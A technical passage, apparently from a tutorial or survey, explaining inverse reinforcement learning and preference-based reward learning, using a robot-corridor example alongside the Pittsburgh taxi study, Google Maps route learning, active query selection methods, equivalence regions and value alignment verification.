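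In practice the designer subtracts a penalty for large weights. Ziebart and colleagues penalise squared weights in the cabbie study, to stop the weights on highly specialised features from growing until the model fits the training routes perfectly. In the corridor, subtracting 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights from the average log-likelihood gives weights of about (0.65, 1.17), a ratio of 1.78. Using 0.01 instead gives (1.12, 2.09), a ratio of 1.87. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the weights keep growing and the ratio approaches 2. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm gives the same ratio, and in both cases it comes from where A and C lie relative to B.

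Unlike in the corridor, drivers on a road network can go round in circles, so Z(w) sums over infinitely many paths. The sum is finite only if the probability of a path falls with length faster than the number of paths grows. If every junction offers three onward roads, each road's reward has to be below −log 3, about −1.1. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) proves the general condition and reports large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero. The highest reward the model allows for a road therefore depends partly on how much the roads branch, which has nothing to do with what drivers want.

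### When actions have uncertain results

Everything so far assumes that an action always leads to the same next state. When outcomes are random, the 2008 method multiplies each path's exp(reward) by the probability of the random outcomes along that path. Ziebart and colleagues described this as an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The formula treats luck almost as if it were a choice. Suppose the robot can either wait safely, for a reward of −1, or dash past the person, which earns a total reward of 0 half the time and ends in a collision the other half. However large the penalty for collisions, dashing scores at least ½ × e⁰ = 0.5, while waiting scores e⁻¹, or 0.37. The model therefore predicts that people will dash at least 58% of the time. To fit a person who waits 95% of the time, it would have to give waiting a reward of at least +2.25, and a designer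 would wrongly conclude that this careful person likes delays. Gleave and Toyer use a similar example, a risky shortcut, to show that the formula leads to risk-seeking behaviour.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy they maximise. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action given what the person could know at the time, and leaves out the randomness of the world. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the part that drops out "bonus entropy". The change to the backward pass is small:

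2008: log Z(action) = reward + log of the average of Z(next state)
2010: log Z(action) = reward + average of log Z(next state)

With a collision worth −100, the log-scale score is now −50 for dashing and −1 for waiting, so the model gives dashing a probability close to zero. When each action has only one possible result, there is nothing to average, so the two versions are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

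Snoswell and colleagues gave the 2008 formula a proper derivation, as the distribution closest to the environment's randomness among those that match the feature totals. They also found that the published algorithms computed the gradient only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and that an exact algorithm learned rewards better. But the formula is unchanged, so it still overestimates the chance of lucky outcomes.

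The 2010 paper also proves that the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case log-loss of any way of predicting the person's actions from the matched totals. This result doesn't bound how far any weight is from the person's own.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers

The best-known test of the method used taxi trips in Pittsburgh. Ziebart and colleagues recorded GPS data from the cabs of 25 Yellow Cab drivers for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. They matched the readings to a map of more than 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding the roughly 30% that were too short, too noisy or too circular, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

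Each path had 22 features: its miles by road type, by speed category and by number of lanes, and its number of turns of each kind. All 25 drivers shared one weight vector. To save time, training compared each trip with a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of every possible route.

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) introduced the main alternative. Its method looks for weights that make the demonstrated route score better than every other route by a margin, with a wider margin for routes that differ more from the demonstration. Like maximum entropy, it settles on one weight vector, but it doesn't model mistakes. With real people, there are usually no weights that make the recorded routes both optimal and clearly better than the rest, so the method has to compromise in ways that can make its predictions worse.

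An alternative, the action-based model, gives each turn a probability based on the best route available after it. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first turn. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first turn, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

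| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based model | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Cheapest route under the action-based model's weights | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The gains are statistically significant and were measured on routes not used in training. The action-based weights do nearly as well, so most of the improvement over the fastest route comes from learning weights while allowing for mistakes. Maximum entropy has a larger lead in the probability it assigns to the route a driver actually took. Its average log-probability is −6.85, against −7.91 for the action-based weights, which with natural logarithms makes the actual route nearly three times as likely.

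The weights clearly help to predict where a taxi will go. The study gives much less support for reading each weight as a reason the drivers had, though that reading is tempting, particularly because Ziebart and colleagues also plot the learned costs in seconds.

The vector is an average over 25 people. Suppose ten people walk the corridor, and two always take A, seven always take B and one always takes C. The totals are the same as for our single inconsistent demonstrator, so the weights are again (0.443, 0.713). But the two who take A would accept at most 40 seconds of delay to avoid a minute of closeness, and the one who takes C would accept at least six minutes. The ratio of 1.61 describes none of these three people. The model treats steady differences between people as if they were one person's lapses. In a survey in the cabbie paper, 21 students chose between seven routes for a familiar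 trip, and the most popular route never got more than eight votes.

The drivers' own account of their motives also differs from the feature list. Ziebart and colleagues asked them to rate influences on their routes from 1 to 5. Accidents and construction scored highest, with averages of 4.50 and 4.42. Time of day averaged 4.31, sports events 4.27, and weather, the lowest, 3.62. None of these is among the 22 features. If drivers avoid the interstate because it jams at rush hour, the model can only represent this as a lower reward for interstates, or perhaps for fast roads or those with many lanes.

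"Navigate Like a Cabbie" added traffic reports, closures, time of day and a separate feature for each road segment. The model then matched 82.6% of the distance, but it also trained on 80% of the routes instead of 20%, so the added features may not account for all of the improvement. With one for every road segment, there are far too many weights for anyone to read. The paper states that the model can learn to imitate drivers' avoidance of stressful routes without understanding that the routes are stressful.

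### From Pittsburgh to Google Maps

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the maximum-entropy principle to large populations in which each agent responds to the average behaviour of the others. It gives the same reason for using the principle as was given in 2008, that many rewards explain the same behaviour, and describes the reward as "recovered implicitly through the feature-matching constraint".

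The largest test on roads so far is the Google Maps study, which used 110 million training routes and a road graph of 200 million states. It measured how often a model's best driving route was identical to the driver's in nine metropolitan areas. With linear rewards, the fastest route matched the driver's 40.3% of the time, maximum margin planning 42.4% and maximum entropy 45.2%. The three methods ranked in the same order in Pittsburgh fifteen years earlier, with far less data. Travel time plus a few hand-tuned penalties, for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, matched 42.7% of the time.

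The best result, 50.3%, came from a hybrid that uses all paths for the first ten steps and only the best route after that. Maximum entropy with the same reward reached 50.1%, so most of the gain came from the richer reward, which combines a neural network with a separate adjustable number for every edge in the road graph. The worldwide version has 360 million parameters.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* explains some of those numbers. In Nottingham, the map marked a stretch of road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that stretch, which cancels the map's mistake and sends people the way they really drive. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a segment that the map wrongly listed as drivable. The researchers found more examples by looking for the largest rewards in a region. Rewards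 like these correct errors in the map, so a designer who read them as drivers' preferences would be mistaken.

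## How do preference queries narrow down the weights?

When a person always takes the small detour, their demonstrations show only that the trade-off ratio is between 2/3 and 6, however many runs the robot records. With a preference query, the robot chooses which two trajectories the person compares, so it can pick a pair whose answer will narrow that range. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a demonstration records what the person did at every step. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this an important limitation of comparisons. Much of the research is therefore about how to choose the next query.

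### What an answer rules out

Suppose first that the person never makes a mistake and always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. If they prefer B to A, then w · φ(B) is at least w · φ(A), which we can rearrange as

w · (φ(B) − φ(A)) ≥ 0.

The robot knows ψ, the difference in features between the two options, so the only unknown is w. The weight vectors with w · ψ = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin, and the answer rules out everything on one side of it, leaving a halfspace. In the corridor, comparing B with A gives ψ = (−2, 3), so the answer "B over A" leaves the weights with 3w₂ ≥ 2w₁. The answer "B over C" leaves those with 6w₁ ≥ w₂. A consistent demonstrator of B gave us these same two conditions earlier, so here one demonstration narrows the weights as much as two answers.

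After several answers, the remaining weights are those that lie in every answer's halfspace. If w is among them, so is 2w. Error-free answers can therefore determine the direction of the weight vector but not its length. They also don't show how much the person prefers the chosen option, which is why some researchers replace the choice with a slider.

With two features, the direction of the weight vector is a single angle. Let 0° stand for a person who cares only about travel time and 90° for one who cares only about closeness, so that the trade-off ratio is the tangent of the angle. Suppose the robot starts by treating every angle in between as equally likely, which assumes that neither weight is negative. A person's preference between A and B switches at 33.7°, between A and C at 63.4°, and between B and C at 80.5°. If the person prefers B to A, the robot rules out all angles below 33.7°,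 which hold 37% of its belief, and if the person prefers A, it rules out the other 63%.

A learner that allows for mistakes reweights its belief instead of cutting it. It multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the chance that a person with those weights would have given this answer,

P(B over A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ)),

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1 again. This is the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If the weight vectors have length 1, a person at 0° would still say "B over A" 12% of the time, and a person at 90° would say it 95% of the time. After this answer, the probability that the person really prefers A falls from 37% to 17%, not to zero, and later answers can raise it again.

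### Cutting away as much as possible

Sadigh and colleagues let the robot choose which questions to ask because a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories in the training data. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017), the typical question is whether one driving manoeuvre is safer than another.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the steps of the 2017 method. The weights lie in the unit ball, which contains all vectors of length at most 1. The belief over this ball has no convenient formula, so the program represents it with a large sample of weight vectors (1,000 in their own experiments), in which likelier vectors turn up more often. It then searches over starting positions, the movements of other cars and two sets of controls for the robot's car, looking for the pair of trajectories with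 the highest value of

min { E[1 − P(first preferred | w)], E[1 − P(second preferred | w)] }.

Here E is an average over the belief, and each term is the amount of belief, or volume, that one of the answers would remove. Maximising the smaller term ensures that the query removes a good amount whichever answer the person gives. In the corridor, with error-free answers, comparing A with B removes at least 37% of the belief, A with C at least 30% and B with C at least 11%, so the method would ask about A and B.

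The search chooses questions one at a time, without planning ahead. Sadigh and colleagues proved that it still comes close to the best possible strategy if it may ask more questions. As Bıyık and Sadigh state the bound, with ln(1/ε) times as many questions, the search removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best strategy would remove. About three times as many questions are enough to remove 95% of that volume.

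In a simulated driving task, the 2017 method approached the true weights faster than methods that used random queries or chose from existing trajectories. Sadigh and colleagues then ran a user study and found that the rewards learned for different participants were similar. Bıyık and Sadigh found the same among their own drivers and attributed it to the task, which mostly captures ordinary driving. That is plausible, but the rewards might also look similar because a handful of driving features cannot express how people differ.

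### Why the best question can be useless

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal has an awkward optimum, a question in which both trajectories are identical. For any w, the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1, so the two averages in the formula also add up to 1, and the smaller one cannot exceed one half. If the trajectories are identical, each is chosen half the time whatever w is, so both averages equal that maximum of one half.

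Every weight vector then loses half its probability, which the formula counts as removing half the volume. But once the program rescales the belief, it is exactly the same as before. A robot that asked this question again and again would satisfy the bound above and learn nothing. In practice, the search usually gets stuck at some other pair before it finds this one, and Bıyık and colleagues remark that volume removal works well because of this defect in the search, not in spite of it. (Their theorem concerns the exact choice formula. Bıyık and Sadigh speed up their sampling by replacing the probability with min(1, exp(w · ψ)), and if the search used that too, identical trajectories would score zero.)

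Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest information gain,

H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known, which comes from the person's hesitation. The best question is therefore one that the person can answer with confidence but whose answer the robot cannot predict. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero.

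The two rules disagree in the corridor. The last two columns below use the noisy choice model, with β = 1 and weight vectors of length 1:

| Question | Volume removed at worst, no mistakes | Volume removed at worst, noisy answers | Information gain, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or A | 0% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A or B | 37% | 39% | 0.27 bits |
| A or C | 30% | 30% | 0.54 bits |
| B or C | 11% | 14% | 0.22 bits |

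Among the questions that offer a real choice, volume removal ranks "A or B?" highest because it splits the belief most evenly. Information gain ranks "A or C?" highest by a wide margin. A and C differ by eight seconds of travel and four seconds of closeness, so most people would clearly prefer one, and their answer would be more reliable.

Bıyık and colleagues tested volume removal and information gain on 100 simulated people in each of four tasks, and information gain approached the true weights faster in all four. They then asked 15 people about simulated driving and ball-tossing and 12 people about a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. For driving and tossing, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs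 that people could not tell apart, and people significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. The participants had first ranked the features in plain language, to encourage consistent answers. This probably reduced noise in the learning, but the answers may partly reflect the ranking exercise.

The same paper adds an "About Equal" answer, which led simulated people to make mistakes less often. It also lets the designer assign each question a cost, and the robot stops asking once no question's information gain exceeds its cost. One of the costs tested favours questions in which a single feature differs much more than the rest, since these may be easier to interpret.

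Choosing questions by information gain can leave the person watching mediocre behaviour even as the robot's estimate improves. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving through Interaction* that, as the estimate gets better, the most informative trajectories are those that score equally under it, and these can earn rewards close to zero. They combined information gain with an evolutionary search, which generates new trajectories around those the person ranked highly and picks a varied set to show next. In simulations with 30 rounds of ranking four trajectories, they measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, averaged over the rounds. With four features, information gain alone averaged 0.93, against 0.88 for the combined method. With 32 features, it averaged 0.37, against 0.52, and took about six seconds to compute each question, against five milliseconds.

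### Batches, and starting from a demonstration

Waits were much longer in earlier systems. When the program computed questions one by one, Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per question in the driving task and 177 seconds in Lunar Lander. They cut these averages to about five and four seconds by preparing ten questions at a time, though part of the saving came from choosing among 500,000 trajectory pairs sampled in advance instead of searching a continuous space.

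Similar questions have similar scores, so a batch can contain ten versions of almost the same question. The method that handled this best starts from the 200 highest-scoring pairs, finds the two that are most alike, discards the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left. The robot cannot use answers from a batch to choose other questions in it, so it usually needs more questions in total. In a test designed to isolate this effect, the robot learned more per answer when it asked one question at a time.

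Ten people each answered 150 questions from this method in the driving and tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, with the speed fixed and only the steering left to optimise, which is a lot of answers for four weights. Two of the ten people had noticeably different collision weights. One would rather hit another car than leave the road. The other saw some of the collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable for keeping up speed. The second person's weight partly reflects how they interpreted an animation, and a designer who saw only the number could easily mistake it for a tolerance of crashes.

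In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) need fewer queries because they start with a demonstration, which gives a rough belief about the weights that the queries then refine. In simulation, one demonstration and ten queries brought the belief as close to the true weights as 30 queries alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in a robot-arm reaching task. For the arm, which is harder to demonstrate, three demonstrations were worse than one because several poor examples concentrated the belief around the wrong weights.

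Their formula for the starting belief makes the probability of w after a demonstration ζ proportional to exp(β w · φ(ζ)). The maximum-entropy formula also divides by Z(w), the sum of this exponential over all the paths the person could have taken. Leaving out Z(w) is harmless only if it is about the same for all weights, and in the corridor it is not. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1, the belief starts out uniform over their angles from 0° to 90°, β is 1, and the person demonstrates B. With Z(w) included, the probability that B is the person's best trajectory rises from 52% to 71%. Without it, the probability that C is best ends up at 85%.

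This happens because the shortened formula favours any weights that give B a high total, even if another path would score higher under the same weights. B's travel time is a large negative number, so the formula favours weights that give travel time no importance. Measuring the features from a different zero point would change the result, although it would not change anyone's preferences. The simulations suggest that the starting belief can still be useful, but a designer should not infer trade-offs from it until the person has answered some queries.

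Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm both with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 queries. The participants significantly preferred the second method and its results, although they did not find it easier to use. Several complained that each question took about 45 seconds to compute. Some of the robots trained only on demonstrations made no attempt to reach the goal, because their rewards put too much weight on avoiding an obstacle. In one of the test scenes, the obstacle was closer to the robot than it had been during training, and the penalty for approaching it outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

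### Questions about weights and questions about behaviour

All of these methods estimate the weight vector. Wilde, Kulić and Smith, in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, argue that users care about what the robot does, not about the weights in its planner. A question can rule out a large share of the possible weights without changing the robot's trajectory.

This is easy to see in the corridor after the person has said "B over A" without error, which leaves the angles from 33.7° to 90°. The robot can now ask about A and C or about B and C:

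| Next question | Split of the remaining belief | Is the best trajectory then certain? |
|---|---|---|
| A or C | 53% / 47% | Only if the person prefers A |
| B or C | 83% / 17% | Always |

The question about A and C splits the remaining weights almost in half, so the robot should ask it to learn the weights. If the person prefers A, then B must be best, since they have already said that B beats A. But if they prefer C, either B or C could still be best. The question about B and C removes only 17% of the belief in the worst case, but either answer determines what the robot should do.

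A designer who wants to put a trade-off ratio in a specification should therefore ask different questions from one who only wants the robot to drive well in this corridor. The second designer's questions may leave the ratio very loose. For example, the answer "B over C" determines what the robot should do, but the ratio can still be anything from 2/3 to 6. A program that averages over the remaining weights will still print two precise-looking numbers.

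Wilde and colleagues choose questions by regret, which they define as a ratio of costs (negative rewards). Suppose P is the best path for one set of weights and Q is the best path for another. The regret of P is its cost under Q's weights divided by the cost of Q under the same weights. The robot adds this to the regret of Q under P's weights. It then shows the person the pair of paths with the largest sum, considering only pairs where both sets of weights fit the earlier answers. If people can make mistakes, the robot multiplies each sum by the probabilities of the two sets of weights before choosing.

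Once the person has said "B over A", A is not the best trajectory for any of the remaining weights, so this rule asks about B and C. It chooses its first question less well. If we measure regret as lost reward, to avoid dividing by costs close to zero, confusing A and C produces the most regret, so the robot asks about them first. Neither answer can settle its behaviour, whereas asking about A and B would settle it 37% of the time. Like volume removal, the rule looks only one question ahead.

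Wilde and colleagues compared the regret method with information gain in simulation, using ten questions per run and 200 runs for each driving task. With four driving features, information gain found weights closer to the true ones, but the two methods' paths were about equally good. With more features, information gain made little progress after the sixth question, while three quarters of the regret runs were very close to the best path by the eighth. In a third task, which had 19 weights, a mobile robot had to find its way through a building. Both methods estimated the weights poorly, but the regret method found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions.

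Its questions were also easier in the first driving task, where the simulated person had an average 94% chance of answering correctly, against 84% for information gain. Paths with very different costs are easy to tell apart, so the rule produces easier questions without modelling the person's hesitation. But every person in these experiments was simulated and followed a linear reward over the right features. Real people may find two paths hard to compare for reasons that the cost formula leaves out.

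### Cutting through the centre

The 2026 framework by Shi and Knox again aims to locate the weights, and assumes that each answer correctly confines them to a halfspace. The robot keeps a region of possible weights, computes a point at its centre and asks a question whose boundary passes through that point, so either answer removes a substantial part of the region. It does this without sampling a belief or searching many candidate cuts for the best one.

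There are two versions of the centre. Write each boundary of the region as a · w ≤ b, so that b − a · w is the room left between w and that boundary. The analytic centre is the point that minimises

−Σ log(bᵢ − aᵢ · w).

The logarithm gets very large and negative near a boundary, so the analytic centre lies well away from every boundary. The volumetric centre comes from a related formula based on volume, and using it removes more of the region per answer. Shi and Knox recommend it when answers are hard to get and consider the analytic centre good enough in most cases.

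Both versions need O(n log κ) answers, where n is the number of weights, κ = nR/ε, R is the size of the initial region, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With eight weights, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log κ is about 53, using natural logarithms. The actual number of questions also depends on a constant factor that the O notation hides. Making ε ten times smaller adds only about 18 to the 53, so greater precision takes relatively few extra answers.

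Shi and Knox invent the trajectories so that they can place the boundary exactly where they want it. In the corridor, they might first ask whether the person prefers a 13-second trip with three seconds within 1 m of the bystander or a 14-second trip with two. The answer shows whether the trade-off ratio is above or below 1, and neither path has to be one a robot could drive. Sadigh and colleagues also generate trajectories from scratch, but theirs obey the car's dynamics, so the person can watch them.

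As Shi and Knox say, the resulting region is guaranteed to be free of conflicts. This follows from how the robot chooses its questions. Each boundary passes through the inside of the region, so some weights remain whichever answer the person gives. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the person answered at random.

Suppose the person's true ratio is 8, which makes C the best trajectory, and they answer the first question wrongly. The region now contains only ratios below 1. Every later question is about a ratio in that range, and the person truthfully answers each time that closeness matters more. The region shrinks towards a ratio of 1, for which B is best. Because the answers are all consistent with one another, the mistake can't be detected from them. A probabilistic belief would have kept some probability on the true ratio and could have recovered.

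If each answer is right 95% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 53 answers is 93%. Many mistakes will do little damage, either because the two options are nearly equal, which is when people are most likely to slip, or because the mistake comes late, when the region is already small. But an early mistake can be serious, and the bound does not account for mistakes. Shi and Knox assume the person always answers correctly, and they report no experiment with real or simulated people.

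The setup also partly determines the signs of the weights. The initial region contains only positive weights, which assumes that the designer defined every feature so that more is better. If a person dislikes something the designer counted as good, the method can reduce its weight to zero but cannot make it negative. Shi and Knox offer a larger region for tasks that need negative weights.

Another difficulty with invented trajectories is that the person compares lists of numbers instead of watching the robot move. Someone might accept three seconds of closeness on paper but dislike it in a real corridor. Shi and Knox note that unfamiliar comparisons may be hard for non-experts, and suggest rounding the numbers or moving them closer to realistic values. The designer could also let only two of the eight features differ, since such a question can still put its boundary through the centre. A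 few extra questions about recorded trajectories, including some repeats, would add little to the person's work and could reveal inconsistencies in their answers.

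## Which different weights produce the same behaviour?

In the corridor, B is the best trajectory for every trade-off ratio between 2/3 and 6, so a designer who knows only that the ratio lies in that range can predict the robot's path. Two people with weights of (1, 1) and (1, 5) differ by a factor of five over how bad a second of closeness is, yet the robot drives the same path for both. Something similar happens in any problem with a linear reward and a finite number of states and actions, for simple geometric reasons.

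### Corners and cones

A robot can reach any point on the line segment between two policies' feature expectations by mixing the policies. The set of achievable feature expectations is therefore convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. With finitely many states and actions, it is also a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope. An occupancy measure lists how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Every achievable one is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so these averages form a polytope. A policy's feature expectations are weighted sums of the entries in its occupancy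 measure, so the achievable feature expectations also form a polytope.

In the corridor, the polytope is the triangle with corners A, B and C. We can find the best point for a weight vector w by sliding a line at right angles to w across the triangle in the direction of w. The last point the line touches has the highest reward, and this is almost always a corner. As w turns, the line tilts, but it still leaves the triangle at the same corner until it becomes parallel to one of the sides that meet there. Both ends of that side are then equally good, and if w turns any further, the other end is better.

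The weight vectors for which a given corner is best form a cone with its tip at the origin. Together, these cones are called the normal fan. Hidajat (2026), in *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces*, uses the fan to study rewards that change over time, and proves that a robot's old policy remains optimal however far the reward moves within one cone.

For positive weights, the corridor has three regions:

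| Best trajectory | Trade-off ratio w₂/w₁ | Angle of w | Share of the angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct | below 2/3 | 0° to 33.7° | 37% |
| B, small detour | 2/3 to 6 | 33.7° to 80.5° | 52% |
| C, wide detour | above 6 | 80.5° to 90° | 11% |

People switch between preferring A and preferring C at a ratio of 2. The table has no boundary there because people on either side of that ratio prefer B to both, so the robot's path does not change.

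Researchers in multi-objective planning use the same construction. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weight vector. The survey is limited to positive weights, and for those weights A, B and C form a convex coverage set in the corridor. It gives the example of a mining company whose minerals change price every day. The company can work out a coverage set once, then each morning multiply each policy's expected kilos of each mineral by the day's prices and choose the most profitable policy.

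A coverage set also makes new weights easier to handle. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) proves that a robot with such a set can act optimally for any w by taking, in each state, the action with the highest value under any policy in the set. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) considers a planner that must choose its first action from a short menu. The menu loses no reward under any weights if and only if every corner of the polytope is still achievable. Testing a fixed list of weight vectors, with no more vectors than there are corners, is enough to check this. In the corridor, a designer could see everything the robot might do by trying three weight vectors, one from each region.

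### Ties, and a cart in the corridor

With w = (3, 2), which lies on the boundary between the first two regions, A and B both earn −38. Any mixture of them earns the same, so the designer cannot tell from the weights which path the robot will take. That depends on how the planner breaks ties, perhaps on which trajectory comes first in its list. Exact ties are rare among learned weights, but rounding can create them. For example, weights of (0.61, 0.40) make A optimal, but rounding them to (0.6, 0.4) ties A with B. At w = (0, 0), where all the cones meet, every trajectory is optimal.

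The boundaries also depend on the corridor. Suppose a parked cart makes the small detour take 15 seconds instead of 12. B is now best only for ratios between 5/3 and 3. A robot with weights (1, 1) used to take the small detour but now drives straight past the bystander, because A earns −14 and B earns −16. If the small detour takes 16 seconds, B's region shrinks to the single ratio of 2, where all three trajectories tie. If it takes any longer, B is never best for positive weights.

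When the small detour, B, is blocked, the robot with weights (1, 1) takes A and the robot with weights (1, 5) takes C. Both robots took B when it was open because both weight vectors rank it first, but the vectors rank different routes second. Karwowski and colleagues prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if the angle between them is zero, after removing any parts of the rewards that don't affect the ranking. Two weight vectors in the same region only need to rank the same route first.

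### Behaviour that no weights produce

Some sensible trajectories are never optimal. Suppose the original corridor also had a trajectory E that takes 16 seconds and spends half a second within 1 m of the bystander. A person who wants the quickest trip with at most half a second that close to the bystander would choose E. But E has a higher reward than B only if the ratio is above 8, and a higher reward than C only if it is below 4, so no positive weights make E the best. Its point lies inside the polytope, below the line between B and C.

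Adding up features makes this possible. For costs averaged over the long run, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that every deterministic policy is a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures. Feature expectations map this polytope to a shape with fewer dimensions, and some of the corners can end up in that shape's interior.

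*Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) points out that this can happen when there is more than one way around an obstacle, and proposes scoring a path by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum. With weights of 1 for travel time and 30 for closeness, the largest weighted cost would be 16 for E, 18 for C, 30 for B and 120 for A, so the robot would choose E. But according to *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026), a designer generally cannot work out in advance which weights will lead to a particular path.

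If the robot took B on a third of its runs and C on the rest, its average travel time would match E's and its average closeness would be lower, but every run along B would exceed the person's half-second limit.

### Learning a region instead of the weights

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) set out to learn the regions themselves in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*. In their setting, an operator draws rules on a factory map, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid, but may be willing to let a robot break a rule if this saves enough time. The cost of a path is its travel time plus, for each rule, a hidden weight times the number of map segments on which the path breaks that rule. Travel time always has a weight of 1, so every other weight is already a trade-off ratio, in units of time.

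Two weight vectors are equivalent if the same path is optimal for both. An equivalence region is the set of all weight vectors equivalent to a given one. The learner keeps one probability for each region and updates it after every preference query. It multiplies the probability by p, the chance that the person answers correctly, if all the weights in the region agree with the person's answer, by 1 − p if they all disagree, and by one half if some agree and others disagree. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

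In the original corridor, suppose each region starts with a probability of one third and p is 0.9. If the person prefers C to A, the probability of A's region falls to 7% and that of C's rises to 60%. B's stays at 33% because the switch between A and C, at a ratio of 2, falls inside B's region. If the person's ratio is in that region, the answer shows that it is probably above 2. The learner discards this information because it makes no difference to the robot's path here, although it would matter if someone blocked the small detour.

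The method needs a list of regions, which can be very long. Wilde and colleagues prove that an efficient way to count them would imply P = NP, so they sample many weight vectors and collect the different paths that result. They also prove that the learner's belief eventually settles on the right region if the person answers correctly more than half the time and the questions keep providing information about every region.

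Wilde and colleagues tested the method on rules that recruited users had drawn for a real industrial site, with 26 to 52 rules per map and simulated people answering the questions. Within 30 questions, 70% of the 180 runs converged on the right region, compared with 40% when the learner chose its questions by volume removal. They attribute the gap to the large differences in size between regions. When one answer in five was wrong, the figures fell to 42% and 20% respectively. On a university campus map with 50 random rules, half the runs reached at least 90% belief in the right region within 50 questions. The simulated people all had weights of the kind the learner assumed, and Wilde and colleagues say user studies are still needed to show how well the method works in practice.

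If the person makes no mistakes, the learner also has a clear point at which to stop asking questions. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) notes that there are finitely many regions and each answer can remove at least one. Eventually all the remaining weights give the same path, so the person cannot tell them apart on that map.

### Consistent rewards and aligned rewards

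Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward explains a policy also describes a region. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call the set of all rewards that make a policy optimal its consistent reward set. Write Φ(s, a) for the feature expectations of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For a linear reward, the set contains every w that satisfies

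w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that the policy takes there and every alternative b. Each of these conditions defines a halfspace, and the set is their intersection. For a robot that takes B in the corridor, they reduce to the familiar 3w₂ ≥ 2w₁ and 6w₁ ≥ w₂.

A robot whose weights are in this set need not behave well, because the "or equal to" in the conditions allows ties. Suppose a person's true weights are (1, 1), so B is best and earns −13. A robot with weights (3, 2) is in the consistent set for B, but it could take A, which this person values at −14. A robot with weights (0, 0) is also in the set and could take C, at −18.

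Brown and colleagues therefore define an aligned reward set, which contains only rewards for which every optimal policy is also optimal for the human. To test for membership, they compare each action that is best for the human with each one that is worse, and replace ≥ with >. In the corridor, a robot with weights w′ passes if

−2w′₁ + 3w′₂ > 0 and 6w′₁ − w′₂ > 0.

A robot with weights (1, 5) scores 13 and 1, so it passes, even though it weighs closeness five times as heavily as the human does. A robot with (1, 8) scores 22 and −2 and fails. The robot with (3, 2) also fails, because its first score is zero. The tester works out these conditions once from the human's weights and can then apply them to any number of robots without computing how each one would behave.

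Brown and colleagues' theorem covers any rational robot, meaning one that always acts optimally for its own reward, if that reward is linear over the same features as the human's. The tester can query the robot's weights directly, its rewards in individual states, the values it assigns to states and actions, or its preferences between trajectories. If there are k features, the rewards in at most k states are enough to work out the weights.

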